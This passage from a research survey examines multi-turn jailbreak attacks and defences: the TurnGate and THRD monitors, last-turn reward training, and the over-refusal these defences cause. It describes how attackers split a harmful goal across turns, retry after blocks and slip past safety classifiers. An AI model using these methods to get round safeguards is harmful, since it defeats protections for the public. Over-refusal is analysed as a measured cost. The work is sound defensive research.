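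Better evidence for that case comes from the data behind TurnGate, a monitor trained to detect it (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *One Turn Too Late*). The team ran an adaptive attacker against GPT-5.2, a later model in the GPT-5 line, and collected 8,000 dialogues in which the replies eventually contained enough to achieve a harmful goal. They used a second model to confirm that the replies had not contained enough one turn earlier. Partial answers can therefore add up, even with a recent model. We can't tell from the data how often this happens, because the collection keeps only successful attacks. Not every dialogue consists only of harmless pieces either. In one published example, the user's last message mentions the harmful purpose outright.

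*TAF-MED* (2026) studied users who say they intend to treat themselves, and graded replies to them as safe, leaky or unsafe over three turns. Among conversations that began with a safe reply, the third reply was unsafe in 93 of 258 cases (36%) when the second was leaky, compared with 131 of 1,092 (12%) when the second was safe. The partial leak may have caused the later failure, or some requests may be harder to handle at every turn.

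### Finding the turn that completes the harm

Shen and colleagues place TurnGate between the model and the user. At each turn it reads the conversation, the user's new message and the model's draft reply, and then either passes the draft or replaces it with a refusal. Write $x_t$ for everything that TurnGate reads at turn $t$, and let $\text{Suff}(x_t,g)$ be 1 if a capable person could achieve the harmful goal $g$ from that information, and 0 if not. The closure turn is the first at which this happens:

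$$t^*=\min\{t:\text{Suff}(x_t,g)=1\}$$

The closure turn, $t^*$, is the turn at which the model's draft would supply the last piece of information needed for a harmful goal. If that never happens, $t^*$ is infinite. For example, if a goal needs three pieces and the model gave one at turn 1 and another at turn 2, a draft at turn 3 that contains the last piece makes $t^*=3$. If the draft contains only general remarks, turn 3 is not a closure turn, even though the user's message is the same. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't distinguish these two cases. TurnGate isn't given the goal, so it has to infer the danger from the conversation.

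To produce training data, the attacker explored many branches of each conversation, backing up whenever GPT-5.2 refused or said nothing useful, until a judge decided that the attacker had enough to meet its goal. The judge's decision marks the closure turn. The goals came from 400 harmful requests about chemistry and cybersecurity. Another 400 requests, harmless but with similar vocabulary, produced 8,000 harmless dialogues, so that TurnGate couldn't succeed just by reacting to technical terms. All the dialogues from one request went into the same training, validation or test set.

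TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B. It first learned by supervised fine-tuning to output "pass" or "block" at each turn, and then trained by reinforcement learning on recorded dialogues with a reward that depends on timing:

| Situation | Pass | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Before the closure turn | Reward | Penalty, smaller when closer to closure |
| At the closure turn | Penalty | Reward |
| Harmless dialogue | Reward | Penalty |

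In one version, blocking at turn 2 when closure comes at turn 4 receives half the full penalty for an early block. The reward is passed back to earlier turns, so the reward for an early decision also depends on what happens later.

The results on held-out dialogues, in percent, show how much training on individual turns matters:

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at closure |
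|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reading everything | 82.6 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2, reading user messages only | 64.8 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-dialogue labels | 60.9 | 8.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on turn labels | 84.0 | 37.9 | 27.8 | 34.3 |
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

An ordinary safety classifier missed almost all of the attacks, which is strong evidence that they evade checks designed for openly harmful text. A monitor trained on whole-dialogue labels caught most attacks but interrupted 39% of the harmless dialogues. TurnGate stopped 82.3% of attacks in time and interrupted 16.6% of harmless dialogues.

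TurnGate is less precise than its goal suggests, since it stopped about as many attacks too early as at the right turn. Reinforcement learning cut missed attacks by 20.2 points, and about two thirds of that reduction came from additional early blocks. An early block does no harm if the user really is an attacker, but TurnGate often blocks before the conversation contains anything dangerous.

The table also gives mixed support to the idea that a monitor needs to see the replies. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it read the whole conversation than when it read only the user's messages, although it raised fewer false alarms. The two versions used different instructions, so the comparison isn't clean, but showing a monitor the draft reply is evidently not enough on its own.

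TurnGate was also tested against an attacker that could see each block, back up and try another route. The attack succeeded 26% of the time with one round of five attempts, and just under 68% of the time with five rounds. That is somewhat better for the defence than the 78% expected if the rounds were independent, but an attacker with five rounds still usually succeeds. A monitor that infers intent from the user's messages did worse, with attacks succeeding about 77% of the time after five rounds.

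Error rates also depend on how closely a conversation resembles the training data. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version missed 41.2% of chemistry attacks and interrupted 26.1% of harmless chemistry dialogues, compared with 11.8% and 2.6% for the chemistry version. Oddly, both single-field versions raised fewer false alarms in their own field than the version trained on both fields did overall. The 16.6% false-alarm rate may therefore reflect the balance between caution and permissiveness in that training run rather than a limit of the method.

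### A running risk score without training

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, avoid training altogether. (This is again a different team from Ma and colleagues, who made ShallowDefend.) They prompt language models to make three assessments. One rates the risk of the current message from 1 to 5. Another looks for escalation across the conversation, and a third checks whether the last reply may have helped toward harm. A fourth module combines the three into a score:

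$$F_i=R_i+\Big(1-\frac{R_i-1}{4}\Big)\sqrt{\alpha J_h^2+\beta J_r^2}$$

$R_i$ is the rating of the current message. $J_h$ and $J_r$ come from the previous turn's checks on the history and the reply, and each is either zero or a fixed positive value. The bracket gives these checks full weight when the current message looks innocent (a rating of 1) and no weight when it is rated 5. For example, if the square root is 2, a message rated 1 gets a score of 3. The score rises further if it hasn't fallen over three turns in a row. A low score leads to an ordinary reply, a medium one to a reply with safety constraints, and a high one to a refusal.

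THRD lowered X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench from 100% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama-3-8B. Across two attacks and two sets of harmful goals, success rates with THRD ranged from 0.2% to 4.0%. Over-refusal on XSTest rose by 2.8 percentage points on each model, to 12.4% on Qwen and 18.8% on Llama. The Qwen over-refusal figure is probably slightly too low, because Ma, Xu and colleagues compared several prompts on that measure and the figure comes from the best one.

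The larger problem is that once THRD refuses a message, even by mistake, it refuses everything else in the conversation. XSTest can't measure the effect of this because it tests single messages. If every message in a ten-turn conversation were as borderline as those in XSTest, and each independently had a 2.8% chance of a false alarm, about 25% of harmless users would lose the rest of their conversation at some point. Ma, Xu and colleagues accept this risk because they designed THRD for settings where security comes first.

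THRD also checks each reply only after the user has received it. It can react at the next turn, but unlike TurnGate, it can't withhold a reply that completes the harm.

### What a monitor costs

Researchers who prefer to train the model itself object that a monitor can only add refusals. If a model needlessly refuses a share $o$ of harmless requests, and a monitor blocks a share $g$ of the harmless answers that remain, total over-refusal is

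$$o+(1-o)\,g$$

which can't be lower than $o$. WaltzRL's comparison with Llama Guard 4 bears this out, since adding the classifier raised over-refusal on both the original model and the trained one. By this formula, the classifier blocked about 5.5% of the original model's harmless answers and 6.9% of the trained model's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards do more damage to a model that rarely over-refuses. Much of the difference arises simply because such a model gives more answers that a classifier can block. A monitor that asks for a revision, as in WaltzRL, avoids this limit because it can also correct needless refusals.

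When attacks are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked conversations are harmless. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations are attacks, and the harmless ones all look as suspicious as those in TurnGate's test. TurnGate would stop 82 attacks and interrupt about 1,640 harmless conversations, so about one block in 21 would be correct. Ordinary conversations look far less suspicious, so the real ratio should be much better, but nobody has published it.

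The extra computation is a smaller drawback. Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate, with only 4 billion parameters, adds negligible delay per turn. However, the user can't start reading a reply until the monitor has seen all of it. An advantage of monitors is that developers can update them without retraining the main model.

*SpecGuard* (2026) raises another problem with TurnGate and THRD, that they leave the definition of a violation implicit in weights, prompts or scores. A developer who wants to know why one of them stopped a pharmacist has no written rule to inspect or correct. SpecGuard proposes defining violations with explicit rules about how a conversation unfolds, which a program can check.

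A check limited to one conversation cannot detect a task split across several. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August that Cisco Talos had found criminals splitting tasks this way in prompt logs recovered from attackers' machines. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-turn attacks, detecting this requires linking separate sessions and combining their evidence, so a provider would have to keep and compare much more of what its harmless users write.

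## How failures build up over a conversation, and which turn to train

Training the model itself requires choosing which turn to reward, much as a monitor like TurnGate has to choose which turn to block. The best turn to reward depends on why long attacks succeed. If each exchange weakens the model's refusals a little, training should start at the turns where the weakening begins. If a long conversation mainly gives the attacker more tries, it may be enough to train the model to refuse reliably whenever the attacker makes the harmful request.

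### Weaker refusals or more tries

The two explanations are easy to confuse, because both predict that longer attacks succeed more often. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) offers a useful way to separate them. It studies how long models keep to a correct answer under pressure, but the same mathematics applies to refusals. Let the hazard $h(t)$ be the probability that the first unsafe reply comes at turn $t$, given that all earlier replies were safe. The probability of getting through $t$ turns safely is then

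$$S(t)=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\big(1-h(u)\big)$$

If the hazard is 20% at every turn, 67% of five-turn attacks succeed, although the model is no weaker at turn 5 than at turn 1. If the hazard rises over the five turns from 5% to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, 71% succeed. The overall success rate therefore barely distinguishes a model that weakens from one that doesn't. The survival curves in *SaFeR-Steer* are also ambiguous. They show that models trained on dialogues stayed safe for longer over ten turns than untrained ones, but training could have either lowered the hazard equally at every turn or stopped it from rising.

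*AutoAdv* (2025) shows how this can mislead. Its attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% in a single turn, and the paper attributes the difference partly to the erosion of the model's defences. But five independent tries at 35% each would succeed 88% of the time. Real tries would succeed somewhat less often because some goals are harder than others, so erosion may have contributed a little, but it isn't needed to explain the result. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), an earlier comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, ran each prompt only once and acknowledges that chance may account for some of the differences.

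A fair test would give two attackers the same number of queries and the same feedback, but let only one build up a history that the target model can see. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses part of this design. It allows each multi-turn attack one attempt of up to five turns and gives the single-turn methods a roughly similar number of calls to the target. One single-turn method, PAIR, gets five queries and uses each reply to write the next query, but the target never sees the earlier attempts. But the methods also differ in how they write and revise their messages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the history.

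The Red Queen experiments by Jiang and colleagues, which used fixed messages, come closer. Against GPT-4o, spreading a cover story over several turns helped the attack, but repeating a bare request hardly did. Against Llama-3-8B, even spreading out the cover story made the attack less successful. Length alone doesn't seem to have much effect, while the content of the turns can matter a lot.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on how much attackers gain from extra search. It ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours, first with up to 50 interactions and then with at most ten and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the smaller budget cut X-Teaming's success rate from 56.6% to 31.8%, while Crescendo's stayed at about 24%. Three of the five attacks became much less successful on every model tested, but Crescendo, which adapts each message to the conversation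 so far, lost almost nothing. Search therefore explains much of the success of some attacks, but an attack can also succeed in a single conversation without restarts.

### Unsafe replies turn by turn

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) measures each turn separately, which shows more clearly how failures build up. It extends 466 patient-facing medical questions into four-turn conversations in which the user keeps pushing. Sheoran and Hao tested GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without system prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged each reply, seeing only that reply and the message before it, on a five-point scale where 3 or more counted as unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies at each turn.

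| Model and attack | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed script | 34.5 | 50.9 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, same tactics reworded to fit the replies | 34.3 | 54.9 | 54.5 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, live attacker | 34.8 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, live attacker | 31.8 | 28.3 | 10.5 | 4.1 |

Under the same live attacker, also GPT-4o-mini, the two models' unsafe rates were nearly equal at first but differed 19-fold by turn 4. Neither model weakened gradually. GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate more than doubled at turn 2 and then held steady. The rates are per turn, not cumulative, so extra tries alone wouldn't produce that jump. About half of the attacker's messages at turn 2 merely restated the request, so asking this model again often worked.

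Claude became safer as the pressure continued. It named the manipulation in 0.9% of its replies at turn 1 and 38.8% at turn 4, which suggests that a long adversarial history can make an attack less effective. Claude was less robust against a better attacker, with an unsafe rate of 49.4% at turn 2 when Claude itself wrote the attacks. The later turns of that test are unusable because the attacking model increasingly refused to write attacks, and the software passed its refusals to the defender as user messages.

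Some of Claude's improvement may also be over-refusal. The questions include ordinary ones, such as what might cause blurred vision and a headache, which a frightened patient might well ask more than once. Sheoran and Hao didn't test how the models treat harmless patients who persist.

Sheoran and Hao tested a defence in which GPT-4.1-mini classified each message using the earlier conversation as context. If it detected a risk, the system added a warning to the message before passing it to the target model. This cut unsafe replies at turn 4 from 78.8% to 26.6%. By then the classifier identified the correct risk category only 48.5% of the time, but it rarely missed that there was a risk, and a warning about the wrong risk still helped. It also flagged 45 of 100 harmless XSTest prompts. Because a flag adds a warning rather than blocking the message, the number of needless refusals could be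 much lower, but they don't report it. With Claude as the classifier, false alarms fell to 16%, though they didn't test that version in the full defence.

The self-treatment conversations in *TAF-MED* also show a peak at the second turn. Across 4,000 conversations, 26.4% of first replies were unsafe, then 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third ones. The hazard, which is the share of conversations still safe before a turn that fail at that turn, fell from 53.7% at the second turn (1,565 of 2,915) to 16.6% at the third (224 of 1,350). This fall doesn't prove that the models became safer again, since the conversations easiest to break had already dropped out. The failure rate also varied with what the user asked, by far more than one would expect from a single extra turn. Among conversations that began safely, 79.9% of second replies were unsafe when the user compared themselves with other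 people, and 21.5% were unsafe when the user asked about obtaining the drug.

The best evidence for continuing decline comes from much longer conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models of 3 to 26 billion parameters, each against a persistent attacker played by a second copy of the same model. They used only two harmful requests, one about medicine and one about weapons, and Llama Guard 4 judged the replies. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first.

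Most of this decline came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B's safe rate fell from 90% at the first reply to 46% at the sixth and 28% at the fifty-first. If it had kept falling at the same proportional rate as over the first six replies, it would have reached about 0.1% by the end. The conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so the later rates include many conversations in which the model had already given in and kept complying.

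Salmani and Lewis found that the attacker's messages became less openly harmful over time while the replies kept getting worse. They infer that the accumulated history was weakening the model, and that the attacker wasn't just getting better. That's plausible, but they acknowledge that a message can look safe and still pursue the harmful goal by referring back to earlier ones. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* supports their view to some extent, since it found that models' activations drifted steadily away from those associated with refusal as a conversation went on. But it also found sudden shifts when the context gave the model a role to play.

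### How much of the conversation an attack needs

If an attack works by wearing the model down, it should fail without its early turns. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) tested this by replaying only the last few messages of an attack in a new conversation. The attacker's messages stayed the same, and the target model wrote new replies.

Suppose the original attack had reached a harm score of $v_j$ at turn $j$, and replaying only the last $k$ messages reaches $\tilde v_{j,k}$. The effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that recovers the original score, within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

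$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min\{k:\ \tilde v_{j,k}\ge v_j-\epsilon\}$$

In one five-turn attack, the last message alone scored 4 out of 5 and the last two together scored 5, so the effective horizon was two turns. Dividing that by the full five turns gives a ratio of 0.4.

Wei and colleagues measured this ratio for X-Teaming against Llama-3.3-70B and for a trained attacker, TROJail, against Llama-3.1-8B. For successful two-turn attacks, the ratio averaged 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, so more than half of these attacks worked with the final message alone. For longer attacks, it was about 0.5 to 0.6. In a larger X-Teaming run, 111 successful five-turn attacks averaged 0.51, so about half of the messages were enough. The discarded turns may still have helped the attacker work out what to ask, but that benefit comes from having more tries and doesn't require the model to weaken.

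The precise ratio is uncertain because a replay can succeed or fail by luck. Suppose history made no difference and every replay, whatever its length, had a one-in-five chance of recovering the score. With one replay per length, and leaving out attacks that no replay recovers, the average ratio would be 0.51 for five-turn attacks and 0.72 for two-turn attacks, almost exactly the X-Teaming results. This doesn't mean that luck explains those results, but "half of the history is needed" may be too literal a reading. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays to get more reliable estimates.

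They also continued attacks that had failed after five turns. Averaged over six target models, five more turns raised X-Teaming's success rate by 8.8 percentage points when the target's context included the whole failed conversation, and by 17.4 points when the attacker restarted from its best point with only the history needed to recover it. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 22.0% with the full history and to 33.9% with the shortened history.

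Keeping the full history seems to have hindered the attacker, much as persistence did against Claude. It should have helped if a long history steadily weakened refusals. However, the restarted attacks used extra queries to choose the shorter history, which gave them an advantage. For X-Teaming, the total number of queries was still slightly lower because the attacks finished sooner, but for ActorBreaker, the other attack tested, it was about 40% higher.

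### Long conversations without an attacker

The idea of extra tries fits a distressed person talking to a chatbot for weeks much less well than it fits somebody searching for a weakness. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. This is direct testimony of weakening from a company that can see real conversations, though it included no measurements.

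OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI doesn't specify whether that rate applies to conversations or to replies, which makes a big difference. If each reply were independently 95% reliable, 64% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one failure.

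OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The update trained the model to use earlier warning signs when interpreting later requests. It also introduced short safety summaries that carry these signs from one conversation to another. In OpenAI's tests, users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

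These conversations are a problem for any training method built around a payload turn, because they may not have one. The user isn't working toward a request, and the harmful reply could come at any point.

### Rewarding the last turn or every turn

Ma and colleagues give ShallowDefend its reward only at the last turn of each training conversation. They argue that most earlier turns in an attack are harmless and easy to answer, so rewarding every turn would mostly teach the model what it can already do. When they spread the final reward over all turns, the Llama-3.1-8B model became less safe, and over-refusal fell to its lowest level.

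This makes sense given how the reward works. In a five-turn attack, a good defender writes COMPLY at the four innocent turns and REFUSE at the last. If training splits the reward for the final refusal equally across all five turns, the refusal gets only a fifth of the credit. The four decisions to comply get the rest, and they share the blame when the defender fails to refuse, though they may not have influenced either outcome.

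The ablation is therefore good evidence against sharing one reward equally across turns. We can infer little from it about methods that score each turn by its own consequences, as MTSA does, or that pick out risky middle turns, as MUSE-D does. Ma and colleagues also test their models in a way that favours the last turn. They judge only the final reply to a fixed script, so withholding something useful at turn 2 doesn't improve a model's score.

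They did train these rival methods on the same conversations. The table shows the average safe rate over five tests, in percent.

| Training | Turns trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Replies to attacks | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| MTSA | Scored by later outcomes | 69.2 | 84.8 |
| MUSE-D | Risky middle turns and the end | 67.2 | 85.7 |
| ShallowDefend, rule-based | Last turn only | 90.4 | 93.4 |

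Training earlier turns did no better than standard DPO on Llama and about five points better on Qwen. The Qwen result is uncertain because Ma and colleagues had to change each method's settings to make it work on that model, and for MUSE-D they switched to training pairs with far more refusals. ShallowDefend did much better than all three, but it also has the model write down a decision and uses reinforcement learning, so its lead can't be attributed to the choice of turn.

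Wei and colleagues ran a cleaner test on TurnGate, changing only how far rewards travel back through the conversation. If $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$ and $T$ is the last turn, the decision at turn $i$ learns from

$$A_i^{(K)}=\sum_{j=i}^{\min(i+K,\,T)} r_j$$

With $K=0$, training judges each decision only by its own reward, while a large $K$ also counts everything that follows. Longer windows scored better at TurnGate's usual blocking threshold, but the difference nearly vanished once each version had a threshold chosen on separate validation data. The combined scores for blocking attacks and sparing harmless users were then 0.661 for $K=0$ and 0.664 for the full conversation.

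Later outcomes may still matter in other settings, because TurnGate is a special case in two ways. Its training data already mark the turn where the harm becomes possible, so each turn's own reward reflects the whole conversation. It also trains on recorded dialogues, where an early decision can't change what the attacker says next. In a live conversation, an early reply may give the attacker something to build on, and only later rewards would reflect that.

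Wei and colleagues also studied credit for earlier turns from the attacker's side, by reducing the credit that TROJail gives to messages before the effective horizon. With the best setting for each target model, the attacker's success within three tries rose by 6.9 percentage points on average. Removing that credit entirely made the attacker worse in four of nine tests. The right amount is hard to find. Against Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, keeping 10% of the credit raised the success rate from 84.4% to 90.2%, but keeping 30% lowered it to 58.8%.

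*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) takes a middle course, using models that handle images as well as text. It samples several versions of each conversation and gives more weight to turns where the safety scores vary more. If half of the replies at a turn are safe (scored 1) and half are unsafe (scored 0), the variance is 0.25, and if 95% are safe, it is about 0.05. This weighting answers the objection that easy turns would dominate training. The method could still overlook a turn where every reply looks safe but some help the attacker later, which MTSA and MUSE-D are designed to catch.

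Last-turn training makes most sense when the early replies are harmless and the attack depends on one final request. The short effective horizons suggest that many automated attacks are like this, as do the results of Li and colleagues, who cut multi-turn attack success by training on single requests alone. Last-turn training also leaves the model free to answer innocent openings in full. Training earlier turns makes more sense when the harm is spread over several partial answers, or when there is no identifiable payload turn, as in long conversations with distressed users. But it risks making the model guarded with everybody who starts a conversation in a similar way.

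### An experiment to separate them

An experiment could settle the dispute by training copies of the same model on the same live conversations and changing only the reward. The first copy would get a reward for the last turn, the second would have that reward split equally across all its turns, and the third would have each reply scored by how several continuations turn out. All three would need the same reply format and the same amount of training.

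An adaptive attacker would then get a fixed number of messages against each copy. In half of the runs, the model would see the whole conversation. In the other half, it would see only the latest message, and the attacker could restate any context it needed. If attacks succeed mostly because the attacker gets more tries, it should do about as well in both halves, and last-turn training should be enough. If the history weakens the model's refusals, the attacker should do better when the model can see it, and scoring replies by their consequences should reduce that advantage.

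The test would also have to record the first unsafe reply, not just the last, and count refusals at every turn of harmless conversations of the same length. Placing the same harmful request after one, five and twenty turns of unrelated harmless talk would isolate the effect of length, because the request and the attacker's skill would stay the same.

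## How much over-refusal the added robustness costs

Ma and colleagues got their safest models by training with a last-turn reward, but those models refused far more harmless prompts than they had before this training. Researchers disagree about whether this is an unavoidable result of making models more robust or a flaw in the training methods.

Some over-refusal is unavoidable because a pharmacist and a poisoner can type the same words, and a model has to treat them alike. Under Self-RedTeam's reward, the model does best to refuse both once more than a third of the people who send those words are poisoners. But most prompts in over-refusal tests aren't ambiguous in this way. Asking how to kill a Python process is harmless, for example, and a model that refuses has misread the question. A good enough training method could avoid such mistakes without helping attackers.

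Earlier results fit either explanation, that robustness itself causes over-refusal or that the training method does. Over-refusal varied greatly with the training set-up in Wen and colleagues' ablations, and latent adversarial training left one Llama model refusing nearly everything, but those models also differed in how well they resisted attacks. A clearer test is to compare methods that reach the same safe rate. They should refuse similar numbers of harmless prompts if robustness itself causes over-refusal, and widely different numbers if the training method does.

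### Seven methods on the same conversations

The comparison by Ma and colleagues comes closest to such a test because every method was trained on the same attack and harmless conversations. Besides the methods already described, it includes SDGO, which rewards a model based on its own judgments of what is harmful. The "instructions only" rows show untrained models given ShallowDefend's system prompt, which contains instructions to state an intent and a decision before replying. The safe rate is the average percentage across five sets of multi-turn attacks, and the other columns give the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

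| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, safe rate | Llama, XSTest refused | Llama, XSB refused | Qwen3-8B, safe rate | Qwen3, XSTest refused | Qwen3, XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| SFT | 75.9 | 14.0 | 45.6 | 59.9 | 17.6 | 40.9 |
| DPO | 69.4 | 10.4 | 34.4 | 80.2 | 26.0 | 39.4 |
| SDGO | 60.6 | 11.6 | 30.9 | 47.9 | 10.0 | 15.9 |
| MTSA | 69.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 | 84.8 | 38.4 | 53.5 |
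| MUSE-D | 67.2 | 8.4 | 33.2 | 85.7 | 20.4 | 40.9 |
| X-Boundary | 86.3 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 64.6 | 18.8 | 49.1 |
| Instructions only, rule version | 66.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 | 71.8 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| ShallowDefend, rule reward | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| Instructions only, judge version | 60.5 | 8.8 | 32.6 | 71.1 | 10.0 | 39.7 |
| ShallowDefend, judge reward | 92.9 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 87.6 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

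Small differences in over-refusal could be noise, because the 95% confidence intervals are ±3.2 to 6.0 points for XSTest and ±3.9 to 5.3 points for XSB, compared with ±0.9 to 1.8 points for the average safe rates. The increases for ShallowDefend on Llama are too large to be noise. With the judge reward, XSTest refusals rose from 10.0% (±3.7) to 21.6% (±5.1), and XSB refusals rose from 30.0% (±4.8) to 50.0% (±5.3).

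How often a model refuses harmless prompts at a given level of safety depends on the training method. On Qwen3-8B, MTSA and MUSE-D have nearly the same safe rate, but MTSA refused 38.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts and MUSE-D refused 20.4%. SFT refused about as many harmless prompts as ShallowDefend with the judge reward, but its safe rate was almost 28 percentage points lower.

But every method that raised the average safe rate by more than ten points also raised XSB refusals by at least 15 points, on both models. DPO and MUSE-D added the fewest XSB refusals on Llama, and their safety gains were also small. Better methods reduce the added over-refusal, but none of these eliminated it.

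The "instructions only" rows show that part of the increase in over-refusal on Qwen3-8B comes from the instructions. In the judge version, asking the untrained model to state a decision before replying raised its safe rate by 25.0 points and its XSB refusals by 24.1. Training then raised the safe rate by another 16.5 points and XSB refusals by only 2.9, an increase within the margin of error. On Llama, the instructions changed little, and training produced nearly all of the safety gain along with a 17.4-point increase in XSB refusals.

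Llama's MT-Bench score also fell with the judge reward, from 6.20 to 5.21 out of 10, a drop larger than the margin of error. Scores on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed for any method, but those tests use plain-text completion instead of the chat format, so they would miss most effects of safety training.

Ma and colleagues call the added over-refusal modest and present a chart in which their models have the best combination of safety and helpfulness. The chart's helpfulness score is the average of the percentage of XSTest prompts answered and ten times the MT-Bench score. It leaves out XSB. On Qwen3-8B, the rule-rewarded model scores 73.6 and MUSE-D scores 69.2, although the rule-rewarded model refused more harmless prompts on both XSTest and XSB. Its higher score comes from MT-Bench, where the instructions alone had raised the score from 6.08 to 7.33.

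### Retuned baselines

The Qwen3-8B half of the table is harder to trust because Ma and colleagues had to retune four of the rival methods, which had no visible effect with their published settings. For DPO, they raised the learning rate and trained for eight epochs. For MUSE-D, they increased the share of preferred replies that were refusals from 32% to 89% by using different preference pairs. For X-Boundary, they added a set of multi-turn examples and used the rescaled retain loss.

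MTSA trains the model toward a target gap between the scores of two replies. It failed partly because the researchers had at first normalized that target, which shrank it to about 1. Restoring the original scale raised the target to about 350.

These changes were meant to make the methods work at all, and Ma and colleagues don't describe tuning any of them to refuse fewer harmless prompts. MTSA raised XSTest refusals by 0.8 points on Llama and 31.2 points on Qwen3-8B. Because the increase differs so much between two models of the same size, MTSA could probably be improved on Qwen3-8B. Ma and colleagues also report each method at only one setting per model. Weaker training might have given MTSA a slightly lower safe rate and far fewer refusals, so a fair comparison would need a range of settings for every method.

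X-Boundary also did worse here than in Lu and colleagues' own tests. It refused more harmless prompts than SFT on both tests and both models, whereas in their tests it refused far fewer. Lu and colleagues had trained it on 500 borderline harmless prompts. Ma and colleagues instead converted their own conversations to its format, and their harmless conversations are ordinary dialogues, so the method may have had too few borderline examples to learn the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

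### More harmless data, or different harmless data

Ma and colleagues trained Llama on different ratios of harmful to harmless conversations, varying them around their usual even split. Adding harmless conversations, which would be the simplest remedy for over-refusal, reduced it only slightly. Adding harmful ones made the model more robust to the human-written attacks, but sharply increased over-refusal and made its answers worse. The safe rate on the automated attacks stayed close to its maximum at every ratio. Ma and colleagues conclude that changing the ratio only trades safety against helpfulness, and they kept the even split.

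This is consistent with the look-alike calculation, in which the harmful share decides whether a model should refuse, because that calculation applies only to conversations the model can't tell apart. The harmless training conversations came from UltraChat, a collection of everyday dialogues. They match the attacks in form and length, but probably few mention killing, poison or explosives for an innocent reason. Doubling their number therefore trains the model further on questions it would have answered anyway.

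The kind of harmless data seems to matter more than the amount. Lu and colleagues cut over-refusal sharply by adding borderline harmless prompts, with little loss of robustness, and Miah and colleagues' training on sensitive but harmless conversations supports the same conclusion. These results suggest that over-refusal is largely a fault of the training method. Adding borderline conversations to ShallowDefend's training set, and changing nothing else, would show how much of its 20-point rise on XSB is avoidable.

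Another way to reduce over-refusal doesn't require retraining the model. Yuan and colleagues, who built XSB, used an attribution method to find the words that trigger a needless refusal. They tried telling the model to ignore those words, having a language model rephrase the prompt, and reducing the model's attention to the words. Each technique made all four Llama models they tested answer more safe prompts, but also more unsafe ones.

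The amount of safety lost in reducing over-refusal varied a great deal. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, rephrasing raised the share of safe prompts answered from 86.8% to 97.5% and the share of unsafe prompts answered from 28.5% to 32.0%. Reducing attention raised the safe share slightly less, to 96.4%, and the unsafe share much more, to 44.0%. As with training, better techniques reduced over-refusal more with a smaller loss of safety, but none avoided the loss entirely.

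Yuan and colleagues report that the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B answered 91.6% of the safe prompts, which implies that it failed to answer 8.4%, whereas Ma and colleagues measured 30.0% refusals on XSB for what appears to be the same model. The difference may arise because Yuan and colleagues used XSTest instead of XSB. Their percentages for the unmodified models fit XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, but not XSB's 340 and 240. If they did use XSTest, their 8.4% agrees well with the 10.0% that Ma and colleagues found on that set.

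XSB also contains prompts on which a refusal is debatable. One asks for Harry Potter's social security number, and Yuan and colleagues count it as a partial refusal when a model replies that it doesn't know the number. A model's refusal rate on XSB may differ from its refusal rate on the sensitive questions that real people ask.

### What the trade means in traffic

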